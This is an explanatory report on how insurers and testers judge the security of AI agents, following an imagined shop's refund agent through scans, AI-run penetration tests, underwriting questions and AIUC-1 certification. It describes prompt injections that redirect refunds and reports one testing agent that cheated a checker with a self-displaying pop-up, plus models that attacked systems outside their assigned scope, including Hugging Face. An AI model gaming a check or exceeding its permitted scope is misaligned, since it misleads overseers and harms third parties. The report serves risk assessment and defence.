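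XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code. For some flaws, XBOW plants a long random string, called a canary or flag, where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got in, since it could hardly have guessed the string. For SQL injection, the agent has to supply two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. XBOW's software sends both and times the responses.

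The shop could do something similar by planting a random string in an invented customer's address. If the refund agent emails that string to a tester posing as someone else, it has leaked a customer record, and no judge has to interpret the reply.

Agents sometimes cheat these checks. To confirm one kind of website flaw, XBOW's checker opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message. An agent found that it could supply an address that was itself a small program, which displayed the pop-up without involving the website. Canaries are harder to fake, but testers can't plant them in many systems.

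With a stricter standard of proof, more real flaws also fail the check. XBOW could accept a single request that returns a server's password file, or it could require a script that returns any file the checker names. The script is better evidence, but an agent may find a real flaw and be unable to write one. Two services could therefore report different numbers of "proven" flaws in the same system because one requires stronger proof.

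Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that something happened, and the owner may have intended it. Dolan-Gavitt cites home storage devices that are designed to let their users read any file. He also says that business-logic flaws, such as a refund that breaks the shop's policy, are hard to validate automatically.

### Whether a flaw matters in a particular deployment

An underwriter needs to know much more about a reported weakness than whether it is real or false. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system that takes a published flaw in one AI project and looks for similar flaws in others. InfraScope uses four verdicts, which the examples in the table apply to the refund agent.

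| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | A concrete attack is possible | An email can redirect a refund to a thief's card |
| Conditionally exploitable | An attack works only if the input meets certain conditions | A harmful file works only if the agent accepts attachments |
| Library risk | The system includes risky outside software but exposes no way to exploit it | A PDF reader has a dangerous function that the agent never uses |
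| Non-exploitable | The attacker has no control or no route, or a defense stops the attack | Only a clerk's internal program can choose the card |

When the first verdict suggests that an attack is possible, and the software is safe to run, InfraScope builds an attack and tries it in an isolated copy. Dong and colleagues ran it on 20 projects to look for flaws similar to eight published ones. InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 (77%) were real. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reported 64 on the same task, of which 25 (39%) were real. InfraScope still missed 45 of the 69 real flaws that the tools in the comparison found in total.

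In most of the seven false alarms, the code could run but the result wasn't a security problem. For example, InfraScope flagged a programming notebook for running its user's code, which notebooks are designed to do. Avoiding such mistakes requires information about who is supposed to control what, and this often isn't in the code.

The software industry has a standard way to record such judgments for published flaws, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement is a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a particular product. Suppliers can publish it in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for security notices. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the flaws in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. If the supplier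 identifies those flaws, its customers don't each have to investigate them.

Suppose the refund agent contains a PDF reader with a published flaw, but the shop's mail system removes all attachments. The shop could publish a VEX statement that the flaw doesn't affect its agent. The statement would become wrong if the shop later allowed attachments so customers could send receipts. Radanliev and colleagues argue that conventional statements have this weakness because they rely on a list of components, without evidence of what the system does when it runs.

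The framework from Radanliev and colleagues starts with a list of a system's ordinary software and its AI parts, such as models and prompts. It records the environment exactly, watches which components the system uses and accounts for rules that restrict them. It then produces a signed statement that others can check by replaying the same run. On about 10,000 component entries in synthetic systems, the framework had a precision of 96% and a recall of 92%. It produced up to 42% fewer false positives than matching components to published flaws. The researchers present these results as evidence that the method is feasible and don't claim the same accuracy for real deployments.

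Like EPSS, VEX covers only known flaws that have an identifier, so it would be no help with the refund agent's main weakness.

### Penetration tests run by AI

Several companies now sell services that prove weaknesses by exploiting them. Escape's engine, Cascade, sends AI agents to attack a customer's live application. According to Hinton's interview with Yacine Souam, a product manager at Escape, the company reports a finding only after a separate agent has reproduced it and collected its own evidence, including the attack route, screenshots, logs and a chain of requests that someone else can replay. Escape's *AI pentesting that becomes an expert in your business* adds that the service keeps retesting each proven finding, which would show whether a later update had reopened the weakness.

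This evidence is much easier to check than a severity score, because an underwriter's technical adviser could replay the requests in a test copy and see the same result. But all of these details come from the seller, and a separate agent is less independent if it runs on the same model or relies on the same faulty check.

PortSwigger, which makes the widely used Burp Suite security testing tools, launched a competing product, Burp AT for Enterprise, on 5 November 2026. *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own* (Hinton, 2026) describes a demonstration on Gin and Juice Shop, a fake online shop that PortSwigger built with deliberate flaws. Burp AT sent 15,312 requests in 59 seconds without logging in, and listed 18 issues. Five were verified high-severity flaws, including one that could let an attacker take login credentials from the shop's database.

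The demonstration shows the product can find and confirm serious flaws very quickly. It is weak evidence of how the product would do elsewhere, because PortSwigger designed both the product and the target. It also doesn't show how many of the shop's flaws the test missed.

Testing the refund agent would also be slower. If the agent took ten seconds per email, it would need more than 42 hours to process 15,312 emails one at a time. A website flaw also usually gives the same result on every request, while a tester may have to send the refund agent dozens of emails to see one success.

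### The danger of attacking a live system

Testing a copy is safer, but the copy can differ from the live system in the settings that matter most. Testing the live system shows whether the weakness can be exploited there, but risks causing the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Hinton notes that an agent as fast as Burp AT could interrupt service or reach customers' data on a real website. PentesterLab (2026) describes more ordinary problems with AI penetration tests, such as agents that alter or delete test accounts and generate thousands of emails. A test of the live refund agent could delay honest customers' refunds. If the agent has a long-term memory, an instruction planted during the test could also remain there afterward.

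The testing agent may also go beyond its task, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Robertson and Metz, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, test environments had mistakenly given the models access to real systems. *GPT-6 Astra Asked Permission* (Hinton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Although these were tests of the models themselves rather than commercial penetration tests, they are a good reason not to rely on a model's instructions to keep it within scope.

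Two sellers, Escape and PortSwigger, say they enforce limits outside the model. PortSwigger says Burp AT's agents can act only through Burp Suite's tools, which follow fixed rules and contact only servers the customer has listed. It also says no agent has left its scope in testing. Escape says it blocks traffic outside the agreed scope, filters out destructive actions such as deleting accounts or dropping data, limits the rate of requests and has switches to stop a run. It recommends test accounts for live systems.

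Such limits work better for websites than for agents with access to money. A list of permitted servers keeps the tester away from other companies, but the refund agent is on the list and can pay out real money if the tester's email succeeds. A filter for destructive actions may not help, because a refund looks like normal business. The shop would need its own precautions, such as orders placed by the tester, a low cap on refunds during the test and a clerk who can reverse them. The shop should also ask its payment company for permission, since it can't authorize an attack on someone else's systems.

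If a test goes wrong, the shop, the testing company and their insurers may disagree about who pays, because the shop chose the scope and gave permission but the testing company's agent chose the action. The shop should settle this in the testing contract and ask its insurer whether the policy covers damage from a test the shop ordered.

### When the attack fails

A failed attempt to exploit a reported flaw doesn't show that the finding is false. All 40 flaws in Sajadi and colleagues' main test were real and critical, and AXE failed to exploit 28 of them. Sajadi and colleagues say a person should still review any finding that AXE can't confirm.

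A tester's failure to exploit a finding should reassure an underwriter more if the tester usually succeeds against real flaws. Suppose half of 100 findings are real, and the tester never "proves" a false one. A tester with AXE's 30% success rate would prove 15 findings. Of the 85 left unproven, 35 would be real, so the chance that an unproven finding is real would fall only from 50% to 41%. A tester with the 88% success rate of AgentXploit's Exploiter would prove 44, and only six of the other 56 (11%) would be real. The 88% rate is probably optimistic for ordinary scan reports, because Liang and colleagues gave the Exploiter an accurate description of each flaw.

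Exploiting some flaws takes an idea that the testing agent doesn't have. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux flaw that had survived more than four years of testing and review. The team's AI agent helped find it, then spent two days failing to exploit it because a built-in defense kept stopping the attack. A human expert saw that an unrelated networking feature could delay one step and create an opening. With that hint and some further guidance, the agent finished the attack, which won a $10,000 prize from Google. If the team had stopped after two days, its records would have shown a serious flaw that nobody could exploit.

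A tester at Bishop Fox had a similar experience. AI quickly identified the two strongest findings in one assessment, but work on both stalled until the tester found an unusual way to extract data. Bishop Fox sells human-led security tests, so it has an interest in showing that customers still need people, but Bajaj and colleagues' account supports the point. Attackers can also hire experts or wait for a better model, so a flaw that can't be exploited in today's tests may become exploitable within a year.

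The value of a clean result also depends on how much was tested. Souam told Hinton that finding no exploitable flaws in 5% of a company's applications reveals very little about the company. The same is true of testing an agent's email channel but not the MCP server that issues its refunds.

These limits support the view of Nir Valtman, chief executive of the security company Arnica, who told Cyber Insurance News that insurers should weigh theoretical and proven flaws together. Souam would give far more weight to reproducible proof. Arnica also sells proof of exploitable flaws, so Valtman isn't simply criticizing a rival's product.

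Valtman's position makes sense if the insurer discounts the unproven findings properly. Suppose one shop has three proven flaws and no other findings, while another has one proven flaw and 100 unproven findings. If 9% of the unproven findings are real, as in the Jev calculation, the second shop probably has about ten real flaws. An insurer that counted only proven flaws would prefer the second shop, and one that counted every finding equally would treat it as more than 30 times as bad as the first. But the insurer has to estimate that percentage by checking a sample of the same scanner's findings on similar systems, because precision varies widely between scanners and codebases.

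Proving a weakness also isn't always worth the effort. The refund tool needs one extra check that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. A developer could add it in less time than a tester would need to send 50 emails and document the three that worked. The shop would be safer, though it would have no proven flaw to report as fixed.

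## How underwriters use scan results

The shop now has a scan report on its refund agent, a proven attack that redirects refunds, and perhaps a fix. Suppose its insurance broker sends all this to an insurer and asks for $1 million of cover. Some insurers would test the agent themselves, some would read the shop's own test results, and some would quote a price without doing either.

Companies that insure AI publicly describe parts of this process, mostly in marketing material. None of these descriptions follows an application from submission to offer, so outsiders have to piece the sequence together from several companies' accounts.

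### From application to offer

An application usually starts with a questionnaire. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* cites one from Philadelphia Indemnity, an American insurer, that asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services. The shop sells kettles, so it could truthfully answer zero even if its agent handles every refund. A more useful question would be how much money the agent can move without approval.

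The insurer may then run an outside-in scan, which checks what anyone can see of the shop from the internet and doesn't need the shop's cooperation. The scan might find an unpatched mail server, and the underwriter could require the shop to fix it before cover starts. It would probably reveal nothing about the refund agent, which reads email from an inbox. It would also miss the kind of fraud that the cyber insurer At-Bay (2026) describes in a guide to AI risk. In 2026, a fraud ring sent AI-generated pictures of fake damage to retailers with instant-refund systems and kept the goods. The ring took $800,000 before anyone caught it, and the fraud involved no break-in, malware or suspicious login.

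Attack tests provide evidence about the agent itself. The insurer can run them, or the shop can supply results from its own tests. In the shop's report, two of the 12 successful attacks produced refunds, and the rest produced only rude emails.

An underwriter who is unsure how to interpret the scan results may refer the application to a specialist. A high coverage limit or a test result that contradicts the questionnaire is also a good reason to refer it. For example, if a shop wrote that a clerk approves every refund, but the log shows one going through in four seconds, someone has to find out which is right.

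The specialist can accept the application, refuse it, change the price or attach conditions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally needs better controls before insurance. The refund agent can do all three, so an underwriter who agreed would offer cover only after the shop changed the agent.

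Scan evidence is probably most useful for choosing such conditions. Suppose the shop agrees to cap total refunds at $500 a day and to check them against returned goods every Friday. If the cap works and the check catches the theft, an attacker could take at most about $3,500 between checks, whether the attack succeeds 1% or 50% of the time. The exact success rate would then matter much less to the underwriter.

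| Stage | What the underwriter learns | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the shop says the agent does | Whether the insurer considers the application |
| Outside-in scan | Weaknesses in the shop's website, mail server and other public systems | Repairs the shop must make before cover starts |
| Tests of the agent | Which attacks worked, and whether they moved money or data | Conditions, sublimits, price or refusal |
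| Specialist review | Whether the tests fit the live agent and the cover requested | Any of the above, or a request for more tests |

### The questions underwriters are advised to ask

Trout and colleagues recommend a list of questions for underwriters to ask about an agent. The list may differ from what underwriters ask today, and Trout's employer sells certification and insurance for agents. The table applies some of the questions to the refund agent, assuming that a clerk now approves refunds above $200.

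| Question | The shop's answer | What a test can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out? | It issues refunds | A log of a refund going through |
| How much human oversight is there? | A clerk approves refunds above $200 | Whether a $201 refund waits for the clerk, but not whether the clerk reads it |
| How open-ended is the agent's job? | It only handles complaints | What else an email can make it do |
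| Who manages AI risk, and what powers do they have? | The operations manager, who can switch the agent off | Nothing |
| Does the shop keep incident logs and records of near misses? | Since March | Nothing, unless the tester can see the shop's records |

Trout and colleagues think some of the most valuable information is about the people in charge, such as whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. They cite no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a company that understands its agent is more likely to notice when something changes. An attack scan can't measure how well a company understands its agent.

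They also suggest asking how often people override the agent. If the clerk approved all of the last 1,000 refunds, either the agent is very accurate or the clerk has stopped checking. The underwriter could find out which by asking the shop to slip a few wrong refunds into the queue. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a related warning from the insurance broker Lockton that human safeguards are becoming less effective and that insurers may come to underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently.

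Trout and colleagues recommend four kinds of test. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, but they are too general for an insurer to price the risk of one shop's agent. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work, while red teaming looks for failures under attack. Chaos testing introduces faults on purpose, such as making the order database return the wrong customer's record, to see whether the agent stops or carries on. An attack scan covers only red teaming, so the shop's agent could get an excellent scan report and still often misread the refund policy.

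They also advise underwriters to reward applicants who share summary scores and offer meaningfully lower premiums to those who give testers deeper access. The second suggestion is better, because a discount for sharing summary scores would partly reward applicants for choosing easy tests.

### Insurers that specialize in AI

Klaimee, a startup that insures AI agents, makes the clearest use of scan results. It scans public data about the agent, asks 30 questions about governance and sends the agent more than 100 test probes. The probes cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, biased outputs and "decision drift". Klaimee uses the results to set a risk score and a price, and promises to do all of this within 24 hours.

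Klaimee runs the probes itself, so an applicant can't submit only the best of several scans. If the 100 probes are divided evenly among five categories, each gets only 20, so even a clean result would be weak evidence. Klaimee doesn't explain how it combines the three parts or what score would lead to a refusal. It also sells certification, which gives it a reason to pass agents unless it loses money when those agents later fail.

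George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's, told Ross (2026) of S&P Global that the company can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's model provider, use of AI and wider business. Testudo also analyzes American litigation data to see where AI liability comes from. Ross's article mentions no test of the customer's system.

An insurer using only those facts would charge two shops with the same model and the same kind of agent the same premium, even if only one limited refunds. That is a weakness if the policy covers theft, but Testudo insures companies against harm their generative AI causes to others. Lawsuits may depend more on what a company uses AI for than on how easily someone can hack it, and court records are good evidence of which uses lead to lawsuits.

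Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it underwrites policies for the insurers that carry the risk. According to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, its underwriters price each risk "from a technical review of each system" together with the company's own data. Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* lists evaluations, audits and monitoring among the evidence that customers provide. It also invites AI security and evaluation companies to feed their "risk signals" directly into its underwriting. If the scanning company sends the results, the customer has less opportunity to edit them but might still choose which agent to scan.

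Armilla's earlier product, a warranty on AI systems, relied on an assessment that the company said took "just a few hours" and allowed it to price the risk. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that data from testing many systems lets Armilla estimate, without years of claims, how likely a model is to fail. Whether such estimates match real losses is a separate question about pricing.

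An underwriter has to match the test to what the policy covers, and the refund agent is an example. In one of Armilla's example claims, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer. Customers sue, and the insurance pays the settlement and agreed defense costs, above the deductible and within the limit. Most of the cover Armilla lists is for claims by other people or investigations by regulators. A refund paid to a thief is the shop's own loss, so the policy may not cover it, depending on the wording. For this policy, an underwriter should worry more about false promises and leaked addresses than about redirected refunds, even if the scanner rated the redirected refund as the most severe finding.

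Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company first examines how the customer developed the model, including its training data and the arrangements for updating and monitoring it. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.

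Suppose the shop gave the refund agent 1,000 past complaints that clerks had decided, and the agent got 12 wrong. The error rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. If the shop receives 20,000 similar complaints a year, it should expect about 240 wrong decisions, and probably between 120 and 420. In Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Michael Berger, head of AI insurance at Munich Re, argues more generally that if the testing is statistically robust, the insurer can estimate a model's errors and price them before any claims exist.

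An underwriter can estimate losses from an agent's test failure rate only if future complaint emails resemble the test emails. Attackers break that assumption by looking for emails on which the agent fails and sending more of them. An attack success rate of 6% doesn't mean that 6% of next year's emails will cause a loss, because nobody knows how many attackers will write. Berger said that errors in AI output and copyright infringement "are not cybersecurity risks."

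Munich Re and Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer, make the same distinction. Their policy offers up to €15 million and pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, not after a cyberattack, according to The Royal Gazette. In Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting says the insurer's underwriting focuses on what the model does and how customers use its outputs. An injection scan would be little help in setting an accuracy target.

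### Cyber insurers

Coalition and At-Bay, which insure companies against cyberattacks, have added questions or advice about AI to their existing process. Coalition's head of cyber portfolio underwriting told Hurley, in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks*, that the company had no standalone AI policy at the end of 2025. He recommended ten controls for reducing AI risk, including human oversight, limits on access, model monitoring and a plan for deepfakes. The only test on the list is for bias and discrimination. These recommendations don't show what Coalition requires from applicants.

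At-Bay told Hurley that its policies deliberately contained nothing specific to AI, because cover depends on the customer having had a loss. An insurer can still ask about AI before offering such a policy. In its August 2026 guide, At-Bay tells brokers to start collecting information on clients' AI governance because underwriters "are beginning to ask for it". It says clients who can document which AI tools they use, what data those tools can access and what review processes they have will be easier to insure and better covered.

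The guide compares this with cyber insurance, where penetration tests became part of the underwriting evidence. It says governance documents "could be on track" to play that role for AI. These documents would be much weaker evidence than a penetration test, because a policy stating that a clerk reviews refunds doesn't show that the clerk actually reviews them.

CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, describes concerns closer to what an agent scan can check. In *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, Snape reports that CyberCube says insurers are watching three areas: how much access agents have, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions, and whether the company using the agents can detect abnormal behavior. A scan of the refund agent's settings would show its access, and a test refund would show whether a safeguard applies. To check detection,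 the tester would have to attack without warning the staff and see whether anyone noticed.

| Company | Evidence it describes | Does it describe testing or reviewing the customer's own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Klaimee | Public data, 30 governance questions, more than 100 probes | Yes, it runs the probes |
| Testudo | Model provider, use of AI, type of business, litigation data | No |
| Armilla | Technical review, customers' evaluations and audits, its own risk data | Yes, it reviews each system |
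| Munich Re | Development process and past performance data | Yes, mainly through performance data |
| Coalition | Ten recommended controls | No |
| At-Bay | AI governance documents, alongside ordinary cyber controls | No |

### Whether a good result improves the offer

Several companies say that better evidence leads to better terms. Armilla tells potential partners that strong governance lowers premiums and improves cover. At-Bay says Armilla gives better terms and prices to customers who can demonstrate controls, testing and oversight.

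None of these statements includes an example of a customer whose premium fell after a clean scan, or one that an insurer refused after a bad scan. They also don't separate the effect of test results from that of governance documents, although the shop could spend its money on either. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a scan result has changed any particular offer, or by how much.

Insurers may have such records and keep them private, since a competitor could use them. Chubb's advice to customers suggests that even buyers don't know what counts. Chubb tells customers that before renewal they should document who is responsible for AI and check their suppliers more carefully. Its separate list of questions for risk managers includes "What level of board oversight and governance evidence improves underwriting outcomes?", which a customer would hardly need to ask if insurers published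 the answer.

Leung and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. They relied on public material and often counted a threat as covered if the insurer named it in its marketing. They warn that their results reflect what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay. The same caution applies to claims about discounts for safe agents.

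The shop could get better evidence by asking for two quotes, one for the agent as it is and one for the agent with a refund cap and a clean retest. The difference would show what the insurer thinks the improvements are worth. If both quotes were the same, the shop might still want the cap, but it would know not to expect a lower premium for adding it.

### Whether insurers require proof of exploitation

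The testing company Escape has not seen insurers formally require proof of exploitation. Yacine Souam of Escape told Hinton that security teams increasingly want evidence to show auditors, boards and insurers, and that a scan report is no longer enough. PortSwigger told Hinton that customers "may well be" using its results on insurance applications, but that it had not yet discussed this with anyone.

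Both companies would benefit from saying that insurers demand proof, so their admissions are fairly credible. But they know only what their customers tell them, and PortSwigger said insurers should speak for themselves. The insurers' statements are consistent with the sellers' experience. At-Bay describes penetration tests as an input to cyber underwriting, which is less than requiring a working exploit for every finding. Klaimee's probes could produce such evidence, but Klaimee doesn't ask applicants to bring their own. Armilla asks for evaluations and audits, and Munich Re asks for performance data. An insurer might still ask for proof privately in a large or unusual case.

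It would also be odd to require proof of exploitation from every applicant, because one with no exploitable flaws couldn't provide it. An insurer could instead require a penetration test, see what the tester exploited, and ask for a retest after the repairs. For the refund agent, the useful evidence would be that the redirected refund worked in three of 50 attempts before the fix and failed several hundred times afterward, including with reworded emails.

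If an underwriter wanted just one number, Souam would choose the average time a company takes to fix flaws proven exploitable. In November, CyberCube similarly urged insurers to make the speed of software repairs a core question. Speed matters because attackers can now turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours, as At-Bay notes. However, a company could make its average look good by leaving its hardest flaws open. If it fixed nine flaws in one day each and left a tenth open for six months, its average for fixed flaws would still be one day. The underwriter should therefore also ask how many proven flaws remain open and for how long.

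### Why small applicants get automated checks

An insurer can't spend more on investigating a small shop than it earns from insuring it. Suppose the shop's policy costs $2,000 a year and the insurer can spend 10% of that on underwriting. That $200 buys 80 minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour, which might be enough to read the transcripts of the 12 successful attacks. The same share of a $500,000 premium would buy more than 330 hours, enough for interviews, a code review and a penetration test.

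The number of customers matters too. At-Bay provides insurance and security services to nearly 40,000 American businesses. Spending even two hours a year on each one's AI agents would take 80,000 hours, the work of about 40 full-time employees.

Trout and colleagues write that automated outside-in scans, and information from the cloud companies that host customers' systems, made it practical for cyber insurers to cover more small and medium-sized businesses. Large companies with complex risks still got more personal attention. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to develop similarly, with model providers supplying usage data and AI agents helping with the underwriting.

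Even an automated test is hard to fit into some insurance for small businesses. HSB, part of Munich Re, designed its AI liability insurance to be added to other insurers' policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. It covers lawsuits over injuries, property damage and advertising, so the refund agent's weakness would hardly matter. Offering simple, limited cover without a test can be sensible if the possible losses are small and similar across customers.

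At-Bay warns that small companies have the same exposure as large ones but often none of the governance. If an insurer checks only their public systems, it may learn almost nothing about the agents most likely to cause trouble. Automated attack tests like Klaimee's could help, since sending 100 emails to a test copy of the agent costs little. But someone at the company must set up the copy and make sure it matches the live agent, and a specialist still has to read any surprising results.

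Trout and colleagues also suggest a standard rating schedule, so that insurers wouldn't have to design their own assessment for each applicant. They base the idea on the American system that scores communities' fire protection from 0 to 105.5, using factors such as equipment, training and water supply. Property insurers use the scores to set premiums. As evidence that rating schedules work, they cite a finding that adopting updated building codes brings $11 in benefits for every $1 spent. That finding supports better building codes, but it doesn't show that a score for AI agents would identify the safer ones. An agent's score could also go out of date sooner than a community's, because fire engines and water mains change slowly and the shop could replace its agent's model in an afternoon.

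## The AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance tied to it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has linked testing to insurance more closely than most. It publishes the AIUC-1 standard, tests agents against it, certifies those that pass and arranges insurance for them. When the startup launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the price of this insurance would depend on how safe each agent was.

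AIUC mainly serves companies that sell agents to large businesses. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, says these sales often stall because the buyer's security team wants test results and its lawyers want to know who pays if the agent fails. Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software vendor that wants a certificate.

### The six domains and the quarterly tests

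AIUC attached the July 2026 version of the standard to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. This version has 51 active requirements, some of them optional, in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent | Outside tests at least every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's data from another | None |
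| Security | 10 | Stopping actions beyond the agent's authority | Attacks such as prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Preventing offensive replies | Harmful replies, off-topic replies, and other risks the company has defined |
| Reliability | 4 | Restricting unsafe tool calls | Invented answers and misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keeping logs and a plan for failures | None |
| Society | 2 | Preventing use of the agent for cyberattacks | None |

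The test of tool calls matters most for the refund agent. In this test, outside experts try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. AIUC uses an unauthorized refund as an example. The evidence for that risk would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, a transaction limit, records of tool calls and the test results.

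The standard calls for transaction caps but doesn't specify their size, so a vendor could cap refunds at $50 or at $5,000. The testing requirements require the vendor to record the results and the repairs, but none sets a maximum attack success rate. Two certified agents could therefore expose an insurer to very different losses, so an underwriter needs the audit report as well as the certificate.

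Human oversight is mostly optional under AIUC-1. Human approval before a sensitive tool call is a supplemental measure, so the refund agent could earn a certificate without a clerk seeing any refunds. This may be reasonable, because a low refund cap may prevent more losses than a clerk who approves everything. But an underwriter shouldn't assume that a person is watching a certified agent.

### From choosing an agent to buying a policy

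Why You Should Join follows an imaginary customer-support company through the process, and its example is close to the refund agent. Combined with descriptions from AIUC and its partners, it gives these steps:

1. **Scope.** The vendor and AIUC list the agent's tools, data and intended uses. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with several agents typically starts with the one that could do the most damage.
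2. **Gap review.** AIUC compares the vendor's policies, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard and helps the vendor fix what is missing.
3. **Tests.** AIUC attacks the agent. In the newsletter's example, a prompt injection gets a full refund that the policy doesn't allow, and another test exposes customers' personal data.
4. **Repair and retest.** The company adds policy checks to the refund tool, requires a person to approve large refunds and removes personal data from the agent's sources. AIUC repeats the failed tests until the agent passes them.
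5. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks whether the controls exist and whether staff use them.
6. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the evidence and issues a certificate. It lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents.
7. **Policy.** The company can then buy insurance, with terms based on the audit report.

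The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment takes most organizations four to eight weeks. That is quick for a process that includes repairs, though a vendor with good safeguards may have little to repair.

Repeating the failed tests is a sensible check on the repairs, but a reworded attack might still work. The later quarterly tests would be more useful if they included new attacks, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says AIUC expands its library of test scenarios every quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, recommends that companies run their own tests between AIUC's.

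Sources disagree about who runs the official tests. Mindgard says the accredited auditor does. AIUC says that it runs the technical tests itself, while the auditors assess the controls. Schellman, AIUC's first accredited auditor, describes the same division, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI audits the operational controls. The "third party" that attacks the agent is therefore AIUC, which is independent of the vendor but also decides whether to issue the certificate.

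The auditors can still find problems that attacks would miss. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. For the refund agent, the auditor could find that the vendor tested a version with a $100 cap while its customers use one without a cap.

Mindgard found no published procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test, so an outsider can't tell whether AIUC would suspend the certificate, allow time for repairs or inform the insurer. The shop should ask the vendor about this before relying on the certificate, and an insurer should write the procedure into its contract with AIUC.

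### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, the policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations (false statements that a model invents). A voice agent might cause such a financial loss by promising a refund the company doesn't offer.

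ElevenLabs did not name the insurer or give the policy's limit, exclusions or price. TBPN Digest says traditional insurers back the policy. Mindgard reports that Beazley has been named as an AIUC insurance partner, but doesn't say it issued this policy. Why You Should Join puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million, but that figure is for the whole program and may not be ElevenLabs's limit.

ElevenLabs published more about the tests, but not how many attacks succeeded. It says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". If the tests were evenly divided, each category had about 417. If no attacks in a category succeeded, the upper limit on the true success rate for that category would be about 0.7%, at a 95% confidence level and assuming independent tests. A 1% success rate across all the tests would mean about 58 successful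 attacks, and readers couldn't tell whether those produced rude replies or leaked customer records.

The tests are also less varied than their number suggests. Mindgard explains that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many versions of the same attacks, such as one injection in several languages. Variants are useful because an agent may refuse one and obey another, but they are less informative than the same number of different attacks.

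ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform, with different instructions and tools. The company says its safeguards take a customer's agent "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so customers still have to get their agents certified. It cites a property-inquiry agent that earned a certificate in four weeks. Ada, which sells customer-service agents, used its certificate to win approval for a deployment at a large social media company, according to Why You Should Join.

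The announcement and Mindgard's account of the insurance mention no claims. Why You Should Join describes only a hypothetical one, in which a software change causes an agent to issue several thousand dollars in unauthorized refunds. The insurer pays only the loss above the retention, the part the policyholder bears, so with a $10,000 retention it would pay nothing in this example. The vendor is the policyholder, so the shop would first have to recover its loss from the vendor, and the sales contract might limit how much the vendor owes.

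### What the vendor can choose

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises two questions that also apply to older security audits. The first is about scope. Zeltser says the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which products to submit and which tools and data flows the audit will cover.

Suppose the vendor sells one agent that answers questions about deliveries and another that issues refunds. It could get the first certified and put the certificate on its home page. Nothing on the page would be false, but a shop that bought the refund agent might think somebody had tested it. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

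AIUC gives similar advice in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, saying that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use of the product has the right settings and controls. It also proposes definitions of an AI agent and of the wider system around one, including tools, permissions and human oversight. AIUC could answer much of Zeltser's objection by putting those definitions in its own standard and printing the exact scope on each certificate.

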